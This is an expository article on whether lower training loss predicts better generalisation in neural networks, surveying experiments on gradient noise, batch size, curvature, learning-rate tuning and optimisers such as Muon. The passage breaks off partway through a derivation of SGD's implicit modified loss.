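# Does lower training loss mean better generalisation? Gradient noise, curvature and multi-task training

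## Training loss, test loss, gradient noise and curvature

The training loss of a neural network is its average error on the examples it learns from. Generalisation is how well the network does on other examples. Training lowers the loss, but people want the network to generalise. Whether lower training loss reliably improves generalisation is an old question, and a hard one for deep networks, which often have enough parameters to fit every training example almost perfectly. Much of the research on it is about gradient noise, which is the randomness that comes from using only a few examples in each training step, and curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends around the solution that training reaches.

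### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label. For each training example i, a loss function ℓᵢ(θ) measures how wrong the output is. The training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓᵢ(θ) over all N training examples.

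Gradient descent lowers L in small steps. The gradient of L is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm moves θ a little way in the opposite direction. The exact gradient costs a pass over all N examples for a single step, which is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of B examples instead, averages their gradients and steps on that estimate:

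θ ← θ − (η/B) · (sum of ∇ℓᵢ(θ) over the batch)

The learning rate η sets the step length. In practice people shuffle the training set, work through it batch by batch, and start again. One full pass, called an epoch, contains m = N/B steps.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. At a batch size of 1,024, an epoch is about 49 steps and 200 epochs take 9,765 steps. At a batch size of 256, the same 9,765 steps cover only 50 epochs. When comparing batch sizes, *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) therefore separates a constant epoch budget, where small batches get more steps, from a constant step budget, where large batches process more data.

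Researchers measure how a network does on new examples by keeping some out of training as a test set. The test loss is the same average error computed on the test set, and the test accuracy is the share of test examples the network gets right. Researchers often hold out a second portion, the validation set, for choosing settings like η or deciding when to stop training, so that the test set doesn't influence those choices. The generalisation gap is a model's test loss minus its training loss.

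The training loss alone cannot reveal that gap. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) reports that the most common student misconception is to declare overfitting (fitting quirks of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones) from the training loss alone. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020) experimented on networks that could fit their training sets even with random labels. A network that has fitted random labels has a tiny training loss but has learnt nothing that would help with a new image.

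### Test loss and test accuracy can move in opposite directions

Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Suppose a two-class network classifies four test images. Early in training it gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45. Two of the four are right, and the average loss is 0.65. Later it gives them 0.99, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.01. Three of the four are right, but the average loss has risen to 1.18, nearly all of it from the last image.

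Real networks do this too. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Late in training, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for much longer. The table shows their figures and the generalisation gap calculated from them, using validation data.

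| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Over this run, the gap almost triples while the classifier gets better. Early stopping on validation loss would have ended training at the first row.

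Soudry and colleagues have an explanation, which they proved for a linear classifier on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Gradient descent never reaches a minimum on such a problem. After t steps the weights are roughly ŵ · log t, where ŵ is the fixed vector whose boundary leaves the widest margin between the classes. The direction of the weights determines the predicted label, while their length affects only the confidence. Every training example ends up on the correct side of the boundary, so its loss shrinks like 1/t. If any test examples stay on the wrong side, their loss grows like log t, so the test loss keeps rising even while the direction improves very slowly. The theorem does not cover a full deep network, but the table has the pattern it predicts.

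Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, split the CIFAR-10 test images into those a deep network classified correctly and those it misclassified, to find the source of its rising test loss. After epoch 150 the average test loss rose markedly. The loss on the correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole rise came from the misclassified images, on which the network was growing increasingly confident.

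Something similar happens in language models. They learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and their loss is again −log p. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a conventional one-billion-parameter model for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens. Once the model began to overfit, its loss rose on both the right and the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. But the gap between them kept widening, and the model's choice of answer depends on that gap.

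The rise in test loss still makes the model worse for anyone who uses its probabilities, for example to refer doubtful diagnoses to a doctor. The claim that a model "generalises better" is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure, such as test loss or test accuracy.

### Three comparisons behind one question

"Does lower training loss predict better generalisation?" can refer to three different comparisons, and the answer may differ between them.

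Within a single run, training loss falls almost steadily, so "lower" mostly means "later", and the practical question is when to stop. In the table above, accuracy was better later in training but held-out loss was worse. In *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), which covers language models with up to 1.43 billion parameters, the best accuracy in single-language training came after the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss 84% of the time. In bilingual training, it came at or before that checkpoint 87% of the time. Stopping at the lowest validation loss can therefore be too early or too late for the best accuracy, depending on the data. Test error can also fall, rise and then fall again during training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent, so a lower training loss accompanies better generalisation at some epochs and worse generalisation at others. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent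 in Noisy Data* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that this pattern is more pronounced when more of the training labels are wrong.

Two runs of the same model with different settings, such as batch size or learning rate, can reach the same training loss but differ in test performance. This difference is the performance gap at equal training loss. Some papers also call it a generalisation gap, which is confusing because it compares two models, not the training and test performance of one. The run with the lower training loss can even perform worse on the test set. For example, Smith and colleagues found that very large batches reached a lower training loss but a worse test accuracy in the same number of steps.

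Held-out loss predicts generalisation better than training loss does. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on four business tasks with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. When the model, task and training method were the same, runs with lower held-out loss tended to get higher marks from an automated judge, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would be perfect agreement.

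Finally, one can compare models that differ in size or in training data. Classical statistics predicts that models that are too large will generalise poorly. As a model grows, its test error does at first fall and then rise, but it often falls again past the size at which the model can fit the training set exactly. This is called model-wise double descent. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes how models that fit their training data almost perfectly can outperform smaller ones.

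Another problem with changing the data is that the losses may not be on the same scale. O'Neill and colleagues found that the number of tokens in each dataset's target answers accounted for about 60% of the variation in final loss, while the model's loss before fine-tuning accounted for 1 or 2%. A lower loss on one dataset than on another is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. Loss was also unreliable for comparing model families. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of the same size, but the judges scored the Llama models lower.

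*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), on the other hand, reports that validation loss alone predicted benchmark results, with language models of several sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of text all falling on a single curve. The two findings are probably compatible, because models from one project have a lot in common even when their sizes and data recipes differ, while models from two companies differ in their original training text and in how they split text into tokens.

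Most of the favourable evidence from language models concerns held-out loss. Training loss can stand in for it only in single-pass training, where the network sees each example once, so each batch's loss is measured on text the network has not yet learnt from. Training loss also needs careful interpretation in multi-task learning, where one network minimises the sum of several tasks' losses. A lower sum need not mean that the network does better on new data for any given task.

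### Noise and curvature with a single parameter

Gradient noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over the whole training set. It is easy to confuse with curvature because both describe the loss near a solution. A case with one parameter and three training examples shows the difference. It extends Thomas and colleagues' example of estimating an average.

Let the per-example losses be ½(θ − 1)², ½(θ − 2)² and ½(θ − 3)², which have their minima at θ = 1, 2 and 3. The per-example gradients are θ − 1, θ − 2 and θ − 3. Their mean is θ − 2, so the training loss has its minimum at θ = 2.

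At θ = 10, far from the minimum, the three gradients are 9, 8 and 7. They all have the same sign, so any batch gives a useful step. At the minimum, θ = 2, the gradients are 1, 0 and −1. Their mean is zero, so full gradient descent stops there. SGD with a batch of one does not stop, and with η = 0.1 its next step takes θ to 1.9, 2.0 or 2.1, depending on which example it draws.

The gradient covariance C measures the spread of the per-example gradients. In one dimension it is a variance, here (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The average of B random draws has variance C/B, so a larger batch has less noise. Some authors, including Thomas and colleagues, use C for the uncentred version, the average of the squared gradients without first subtracting the mean. At θ = 10 the uncentred version is 64.7 and the centred version is 2/3. The two are equal at the minimum, where the mean gradient is zero.

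The Hessian H is the second derivative of the loss. It measures curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In this example H = 1 everywhere. Moving a distance d away from the minimum raises the loss by ½Hd². A solution is sharp if small moves raise the training loss a lot and flat if they do not.

Changing the three losses shows that C and H can vary separately. In each row below, every loss has the form ½a(θ − c)² and the combined loss has its minimum at θ = 2.

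| Favourite values c | Curvatures a | Gradients at θ = 2 | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −8, 2, 12 | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 0, −10 | 66.7 | 1 |
| 1.75, 2, 2.25 | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |

Compared with the first row, the second has a hundred times the noise and the same curvature, and the third has the same noise and four times the curvature. In the fourth, the best value of θ is the same for every example, so the noise is zero at the minimum but not elsewhere. A network large enough to fit every training example is closest to this case.

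The learning rate also affects the noise. Each SGD step adds randomness with variance η²C/B to the parameters. With a small η, it takes about 1/η steps to travel as far as one step would at a learning rate of 1, and over those steps the variance adds up to (η/B)·C. The ratio η/B is called the temperature. Smith and colleagues expect two runs with the same temperature and number of epochs to perform about equally well, as long as η is far below the point where steps overshoot, which depends on curvature. A full-gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηH, so the distance shrinks only if η is below 2/H. At η = 0.6, gradient descent converges in the valley of the first row but diverges in the valley of the third.

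In a real network, θ has millions of entries or more, and C and H become matrices. C describes how much the gradients of single examples vary in each direction. H gives the curvature in every direction, and researchers often summarise it with one measure of sharpness, such as its largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the most curved direction) or its trace (the sum over all directions). The Fisher matrix F is related to both and is the gradient covariance when labels are drawn from the model's predictions instead of the data.

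### From noise to generalisation

Gradient noise may steer SGD towards some of the many solutions with equally low training loss. This would be a case of implicit regularisation, a preference that comes from the algorithm and not from a term in the loss. The favoured solutions may be flat. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives a stability argument for this, which implies that SGD tends to select minima where the trace of H is at most 2/η. Flat solutions may in turn generalise better, because the test loss is roughly a shifted copy of the training loss. In the table above, a shift of half a unit adds 0.125 to the loss in the first row and 0.5 in the third.

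## Experiments in which training loss improves and test accuracy worsens

Training loss is least useful for predicting test performance when the training labels are wrong. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. No network trained on these labels can beat the 10% test accuracy of guessing. The networks still fitted the random labels with the same learning rate and other settings used for the true labels, and took only slightly longer. The table gives the results for runs without explicit regularisation (extra terms or tricks that discourage overfitting).

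| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The random-label results are better known, but the true-label results matter too, because all three networks fit the same correctly labelled training data perfectly and their test accuracies still differ by 33 points.

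The result also holds for the larger images in ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels there without any retuning. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the training set every time, but the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

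*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could only reach fairly simple functions, training error on random labels would have stayed high. It didn't, so such a limit can't explain why networks generalise. But the experiment changes the data, and most people have one dataset and want to know which of two training runs to prefer. Answering that requires experiments that fix the data and vary the training.

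### Large batches and the dispute over fair comparisons

Batch size sets the amount of gradient noise. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on image and speech data, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, and trained until the loss stopped improving. Nearly all the runs ended with a training accuracy above 99%. All six networks did worse on the test set when trained with large batches, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the hardest image task, a deep convolutional network trained with large batches had slightly higher training accuracy than with small batches (99.6% against 99.1%) but much lower test accuracy (57.8% against 63.1%).

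The test accuracy of the large-batch runs did not peak and then decline, as it does in ordinary overfitting, so stopping early would not have improved it. Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference between large-batch and small-batch runs to large batches converging to sharper minima.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, instead attributed the worse test accuracy of large-batch training to its smaller number of steps. With a fixed number of epochs, training with a batch size of 4,096 takes 1/32 as many steps as training with a batch size of 128. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps, at every batch size. If good solutions lie far from the start, a run with few steps may not reach them.

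They applied three corrections. First, they raised η in proportion to the square root of B, which keeps the noise in a single step constant. Second, they changed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. A bigger batch changes those statistics and so changes the function being trained. Their fix, ghost batch normalisation, computes the statistics on small slices of the large batch. Third, they lengthened training until the large batch took as many steps as the small one. Each column of the table adds one correction to the column before it, and the figures are validation accuracies.

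| Network and data | Small batch | Batch 4,096 | Higher η | Ghost normalisation | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
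| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide-ResNet 16-4, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The gap disappears, but training then processes 16 or 32 times as much data. Practitioners usually cut the learning rate once validation error stops improving. Hoffer and colleagues instead kept training at the high rate while training error fell and validation error stayed flat, and the networks performed better after the later cut. Neither curve showed this improvement during the extra training.

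Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, challenged earlier work on batch size with measurements from 168,160 trained models. Many earlier studies had tuned the learning rate at one batch size and used a rule of thumb for the others, which favours the tuned batch size. Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every batch size, and had probably computed batch normalisation over the full batch. Shallue and colleagues tuned the learning rate and momentum (a running sum of past gradients that smooths the steps) separately for each batch size, usually with 100 trials. The best learning rate did not reliably follow a linear or a square-root rule, and in some cases it fell as the batch grew.

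Their other complaint was that the choice of training budget decided which batch size did best. Small batches won under a constant epoch budget, and large batches won under a constant step budget. On two small image datasets where they could train almost to saturation, batch size made very little difference, and they found "no evidence that larger batch sizes degrade out-of-sample performance".

One of their own results is hard to reconcile with that sentence. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches above 16,384, they reached 25% error only after adding label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less confident targets. Label smoothing reduced the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and made no visible difference at small ones. They interpret this as explicit regularisation replacing the missing noise, which is reasonable but implies that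 the noise had been regularising the network.

### Equal steps and a tuned learning rate

Smith and colleagues designed their main experiment to meet both objections. They trained a 16-4 Wide-ResNet, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size, so that large batches had at least as good a chance of lowering the loss as small ones. They searched over learning rates separately for each batch size and always computed batch normalisation over slices of 64 images. The learning rate stayed constant for the first half of training and then halved every 488 steps. For each setting they trained 15 networks and averaged the best 12. The learning rates in the table are effective rates, which include the tenfold increase from momentum. Because the number of updates is fixed, the number of epochs is proportional to the batch size.

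| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 4 |
| 512 | 100 | 94.2% | 0.171 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7% | 0.025 | 16 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 32 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 32 |

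Up to a batch size of 2,048, lower training loss goes with higher test accuracy, as Shallue and colleagues would predict for a fixed number of steps. From 2,048 to 8,192, the loss falls by another 70% and accuracy drops by only 0.3 points, but at larger batch sizes accuracy drops sharply.

Training loss is lowest at a batch size of 8,192, about the same at 16,384, and then doubles at 32,768, so loss and accuracy both get worse in the last row of the table. But the 16,384 and 32,768 runs still finished with a lower training loss than the 2,048 run, and their test accuracies were 2.4 and 5 points lower. Smith and colleagues also checked whether the 16,384 run had trained for too long, and found that smaller step budgets did not improve its accuracy.

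These losses come from the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy, so they are not the lowest losses each batch size could reach. The rise in loss at a batch size of 32,768 is therefore weak evidence about how well huge batches can minimise the loss.

Between the first and last rows, the batch size grows 128-fold but the best learning rate grows only 8-fold, so the temperature η/B falls by a factor of 16. The experiment depends on this drop. Raising η in proportion to B would keep the temperature constant, but curvature limits η, so the noise has to fall at very large batch sizes.

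Smith and colleagues repeated the fixed-step comparison on other networks, and the size of the effect varied a lot:

- A larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 had 80.2% test accuracy with a training loss of 0.132 at batch size 2,048. At 8,192 it had 78.1% with a loss of 0.045.
- The CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation did best at batch size 128, with 94.6% accuracy and a loss of 0.122. At 1,024 its accuracy was 93.8% and its loss 0.028.
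- A small language model, an LSTM trained on newspaper text, went from a test perplexity of 81.7 at batch size 64 to 92.2 at 256. Its training perplexity fell from 23.3 to 15.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.
- An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images of digits, barely reacted. Its test error rose from 2.91 to 2.98 between batch sizes of 64 and 4,096, and its training error hardly moved.

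The LSTM is the clearest case because its training and test results measure the same quantity. Each doubling of the batch size from 64 to 256 lowered the training loss and raised the test loss.

With a constant epoch budget, training loss and accuracy can worsen together. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of plain SGD was flat up to a batch size of about 512 and then fell. Training loss got worse at about the same point, because the large-batch runs had not finished training. Low training loss would therefore have been a good guide to the better run. Such comparisons cannot show whether gradient noise helps. Sensitivity to batch size also depends on the task. In single runs on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with momentum for 90 epochs lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 256 to 4,096.

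### What goes wrong when tuning on training loss

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues fixed the batch size at 64 and varied the epoch budget from 50 to 6,400. For each budget they looked for the learning rate that gave the lowest final training loss and the one that gave the highest test accuracy.

As the training budget grew, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one that gave the highest test accuracy fell by a factor of 2 with batch normalisation and did not change without it. Training loss fell with every increase in the budget, but test accuracy levelled off after 800 epochs with batch normalisation and began to fall after 400 without it.

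With a budget of 50 epochs, the learning rate that gives the lowest training loss may be close to the best one for test accuracy. With 6,400 epochs, it has fallen by a factor of 8 relative to the best one. Because the batch size is fixed, the learning rate sets the temperature, so choosing it by training loss gives far too little noise, and the problem gets worse as the compute budget grows. This problem is not visible in the training curve, because the loss is lower. Smith and colleagues sensibly recommend finding the learning rate with a short run and refining it when the budget is larger, but this works only if the rate is chosen by held-out accuracy.

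Their default schedule tied the final learning rate to the initial one, so they also tuned the two separately. The best initial rate for test accuracy stayed constant beyond 400 epochs and was consistently higher than the best initial rate for training loss. The best final rate for test accuracy was lower than the best one for training loss. Gradient noise therefore seems to help early in training, and a run tuned on training loss would have too little noise early on and too much at the end for good test accuracy.

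The LSTM behaved much like the image classifier, but the autoencoder did the opposite. As the budget grew, the autoencoder's best learning rate for training loss stayed roughly constant, while its best rate for test error fell, because at a higher rate the network overfitted before the schedule first cut the learning rate. Tuning the autoencoder on training loss therefore gives a rate that is too high rather than too low. No simple correction, such as using a slightly higher rate than the one that minimises training loss, works for every network.

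### How far these results go

Smith and colleagues limit their conclusions to the learning-rate schedule and networks they used, and say that someone with enough compute might find schedules that work as well but don't show the same pattern. The networks are small by current standards, and most classify tiny images. They also chose the learning rates on the test set itself, so every accuracy in the main table is slightly too high. That could account for the differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points in the middle of the table. It is much less likely to account for a 5-point drop, since they tuned every batch size the same way.

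A more serious limit is that they fixed the amount of explicit regularisation. Shallue and colleagues had already found that large batches need more of it. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the whole training set as a single batch, which removes minibatch noise. It reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline, but this took many more steps than usual, strict limits on the size of the gradient and an added penalty that imitates the effect of noise. Without random image augmentation, and so with no randomness in the gradient, the accuracy was still above 95%.

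So minibatch noise is not necessary for good generalisation, but training loss is still not a reliable guide to it. Geiping and colleagues minimised something other than the plain training loss to get their result, and their ordinary full-batch run neither trained nor generalised well. Smith and colleagues found that removing the noise hurts generalisation if nothing replaces it. These findings are compatible, and together they are stronger evidence against relying on training loss than either is alone.

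### Replications from 2025 and 2026, and other optimisers

Recent work often reproduces the basic effect, though not always with controls as careful as those used in 2020. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that smaller batches consistently gave lower test error on small image datasets, and reports a gap of 1.61 percentage points between small-batch and large-batch training. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same tendency on MNIST over 50 random starting points.

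*Tula* (2026) reports much bigger drops in accuracy in four image models. AlexNet fell from 82% to 37% as the batch size grew from 128 to 2,048, and MobileNetV3 fell from 80% to 20% as it grew from 256 to 8,192. There is no sign that training was tuned separately for each batch size. A fall to 20% looks more like failed training than poor generalisation by a well-trained network, so these figures add little evidence that gradient noise helps generalisation.

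Gradient noise made little difference to test accuracy in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), where networks learned to predict the output bits of a Boolean function. Full-batch training got a median of 74.32% of the test bits right, compared with 73.65% to 74.53% for minibatches of 16 to 128. Median accuracy on the training bits was 100% in every case. The networks almost never predicted every bit of an output correctly, so they may have been missing something that no amount of noise could supply.

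The evidence is less clear for newer optimisers. The most discussed is Muon, which reshapes each layer's update so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction. *From SGD to Muon* (2026) comes closest to Smith and colleagues' design, with a matched number of steps (about 1,450) and a separately chosen learning rate for each batch size. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, plain Muon reached 77.1% accuracy at batch size 128 and 77.5% at 512. Two variants changed by about half a point, one upwards and one downwards. But a fourfold increase covers a narrow range. In Smith and colleagues' table, going from 512 to 2,048 also appears to do no harm, and accuracy collapses only at much larger batch sizes.

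The choice of optimiser also affects how much a large batch lowers test accuracy. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports about 92% test accuracy for Muon on CIFAR-10 at batch size 2,048, against 87.5% for AdamW (a variant of Adam) and 87% for SGD with momentum. Each figure is an average over five learning rates rather than the best of the five, which favours optimisers that are easy to tune. Smith and colleagues got 94.9% from SGD with momentum at the same batch size, with a different network and more epochs, so the 87% is probably not a strong baseline.

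The differences shrink with heavier tuning. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) gave each optimiser 128 to 512 tuning trials on CIFAR-10, judged by validation accuracy. A version of Muon reached 94%, while SGD and Adam reached 92%. Training accuracy exceeded validation accuracy by 4 to 8 points for every optimiser. That range is too wide to tell whether Muon fitted the training data better or generalised better.

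An optimiser that lowers training loss faster early on may not finish with lower loss or better test accuracy. In *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026), Muon lowered the training loss of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 faster than SGD with momentum for the first 80 epochs. SGD caught up after the learning rate dropped, and both finished with practically the same loss and about 91.5% test accuracy. In language models, however, Muon finished with much lower training and validation loss.

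That last result fits a wider pattern in large-scale training, where there is often more data than the model can memorise. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) compares Adam and SGD on a transformer that classifies images from ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet. SGD had the lower training loss at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones, and validation accuracy followed the same trend. *Nexus* (2026) reports that halving the batch size from 256 to 128 for language models with one and three billion parameters raised validation loss by more than 0.02 and worsened results on downstream benchmarks. The smaller batch showed a favourable bias early in training, but its slower progress outweighed this. The other settings stayed the same, so retuning the learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

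Muon may also reach different solutions from SGD. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), SGD learns the features of a problem one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. A two-layer transformer extrapolated to new but related data when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon. The example is small and constructed, but it is a reason to be wary of choosing an optimiser by how fast it lowers the loss.

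*Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), however, reports higher test accuracy with Adam than with SGD in every setting tested. Its experiments also suggest that minibatches still have a regularising effect with Adam, although the mathematical derivation of that effect covers only plain SGD.

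## How gradient noise changes the loss that SGD effectively minimises

In several of the experiments above, the run with more gradient noise finished with a higher training loss and a better test accuracy. This is less puzzling if SGD does not, in effect, minimise the training loss L. There are two main accounts of what it does instead. In the first, SGD is gradient descent with added random noise, and the size of the noise is what matters. In the second, because SGD takes finite steps on changing batches, the average run descends a different loss, which includes a penalty on large batch gradients. The two accounts often agree, but one kind of experiment can distinguish them.

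### Temperature and the two regimes

Each SGD step moves θ by −η∇L plus a random kick with covariance η²C/B. If η is small, a long run of such steps looks like continuous motion. Researchers approximate it with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a path that drifts and jitters at the same time:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(T·C) dW

Each step advances the time t by η, dW is a tiny random displacement, and T is the temperature η/B. An epoch lasts mη = N·T units of time. Batch size and learning rate therefore enter only through T, so runs with the same temperature and number of epochs should behave alike.

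Multiplying the learning rate η and the batch size B by the same factor leaves SGD's average movement and noise covariance almost unchanged, as long as the gradient hardly changes over the steps being compared. This is the linear scaling rule. For example, four steps at η = 0.1 and B = 128 can be replaced by one step at η = 0.4 and B = 512. Both use 512 examples and move the parameters θ by −0.4∇L on average. The noise in the four small steps is independent, so the covariances add up to 4 × 0.1² × C/128 = 0.0003125C, where C is the covariance of the per-example gradients. The single large step has the same noise covariance, 0.4² × C/512 = 0.0003125C.

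Smith, Elsen and De derive the rule in this way, assuming that the gradients of different examples are roughly independent and that very large gradients are very rare. The rule also requires networks with batch normalisation to use ghost batch normalisation. The noise in a single step need not follow a bell curve, because only the sum over many steps matters. The rule failed for their small language model, whose best learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. They suggest this happened because consecutive batches of text were correlated, which violates the independence assumption.

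The arithmetic also holds only if the gradient hardly changes over the combined steps, so curvature limits how many steps can be combined. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of H is 4, so η must stay below 2/4 = 0.5. At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − 4η = 0.6. Scaling up to η = 0.4 and B = 512 gives a factor of −0.6, so each step overshoots the minimum but still ends up closer to it. Scaling to η = 0.8 and B = 1,024 gives a factor of −2.2, and the run diverges. Once B passes about 640, η can no longer grow in proportion to it, so the temperature falls.

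Smith, Elsen and De call training noise-dominated when the batch is small enough for the learning rate η to follow the scaling rule, and curvature-dominated when the limit of 2 divided by the largest curvature sets η. They saw both regimes when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with plain SGD. The best learning rate was proportional to the batch size up to about 512 and constant beyond that, with a sharp transition between the two regimes.

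Momentum allows the learning rate to scale linearly with batch size up to larger batches. In steep directions the gradient often changes sign from step to step, so a running sum of gradients partly cancels there, and the optimiser can take larger steps elsewhere. In the noise-dominated regime, momentum made no difference if the effective learning rate η/(1 − β) was the same, where β is the momentum coefficient, but it helped with larger batches. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best effective learning rates at batch sizes of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 were 1, 4 and 8 with plain SGD, and 1, 4 and 16 with momentum, which still follows the linear scaling rule.

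The batch size at which curvature starts to dominate noise also depends on the network and the training budget. Without batch normalisation, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network began to fall above a batch size of about 8 with plain SGD and about 256 with momentum. Curvature may dominate at every batch size if the training budget is very small, while noise may dominate at any batch size smaller than the training set if the budget is unlimited.

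The SDE account explains when two runs should match better than it explains why a higher temperature should improve test accuracy. Smith, Elsen and De conjecture that each task has an optimal temperature early in training, which fits their finding that the best learning rate for test accuracy barely falls as the budget grows. But this conjecture describes the result more than it provides a mechanism for it.

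### Deriving the modified loss

The second account comes from backward error analysis, a method from numerical mathematics. Simulating a smooth curve with finite steps causes drift off the curve, and this method looks for a slightly different smooth curve that the steps do follow. Barrett and Dherin (2020) applied it to full-batch gradient descent in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*.

Imagine θ sliding downhill continuously, with velocity −∇L. This is called gradient flow. After a time η it reaches

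θ₀ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L + smaller terms.

The term with H appears because the slope changes along the way. A gradient descent step reaches only θ₀ − η∇L, because it uses the slope at its starting point throughout. To find a flow that lands where the step lands, add an unknown correction ηf to the velocity. After a time η the new flow reaches θ₀ − η∇L + η²(f + ½H∇L), which matches the step if f = −½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so f is also −¼ times the gradient of ‖∇L‖². Gradient descent on L therefore approximately follows gradient flow on

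L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

For L = ½θ² and η = 0.1, one gradient descent step multiplies θ by 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies θ by 0.9048 on L and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin, Barrett and De, 2021) extends the argument to minibatches. It assumes that SGD uses every example exactly once per epoch, as practitioners usually do. Let L₁, …, L_m be the losses on the m batches, and let g_k and H_k be the gradient and Hessian of L_k at θ₀, the parameters at the start of the epoch.

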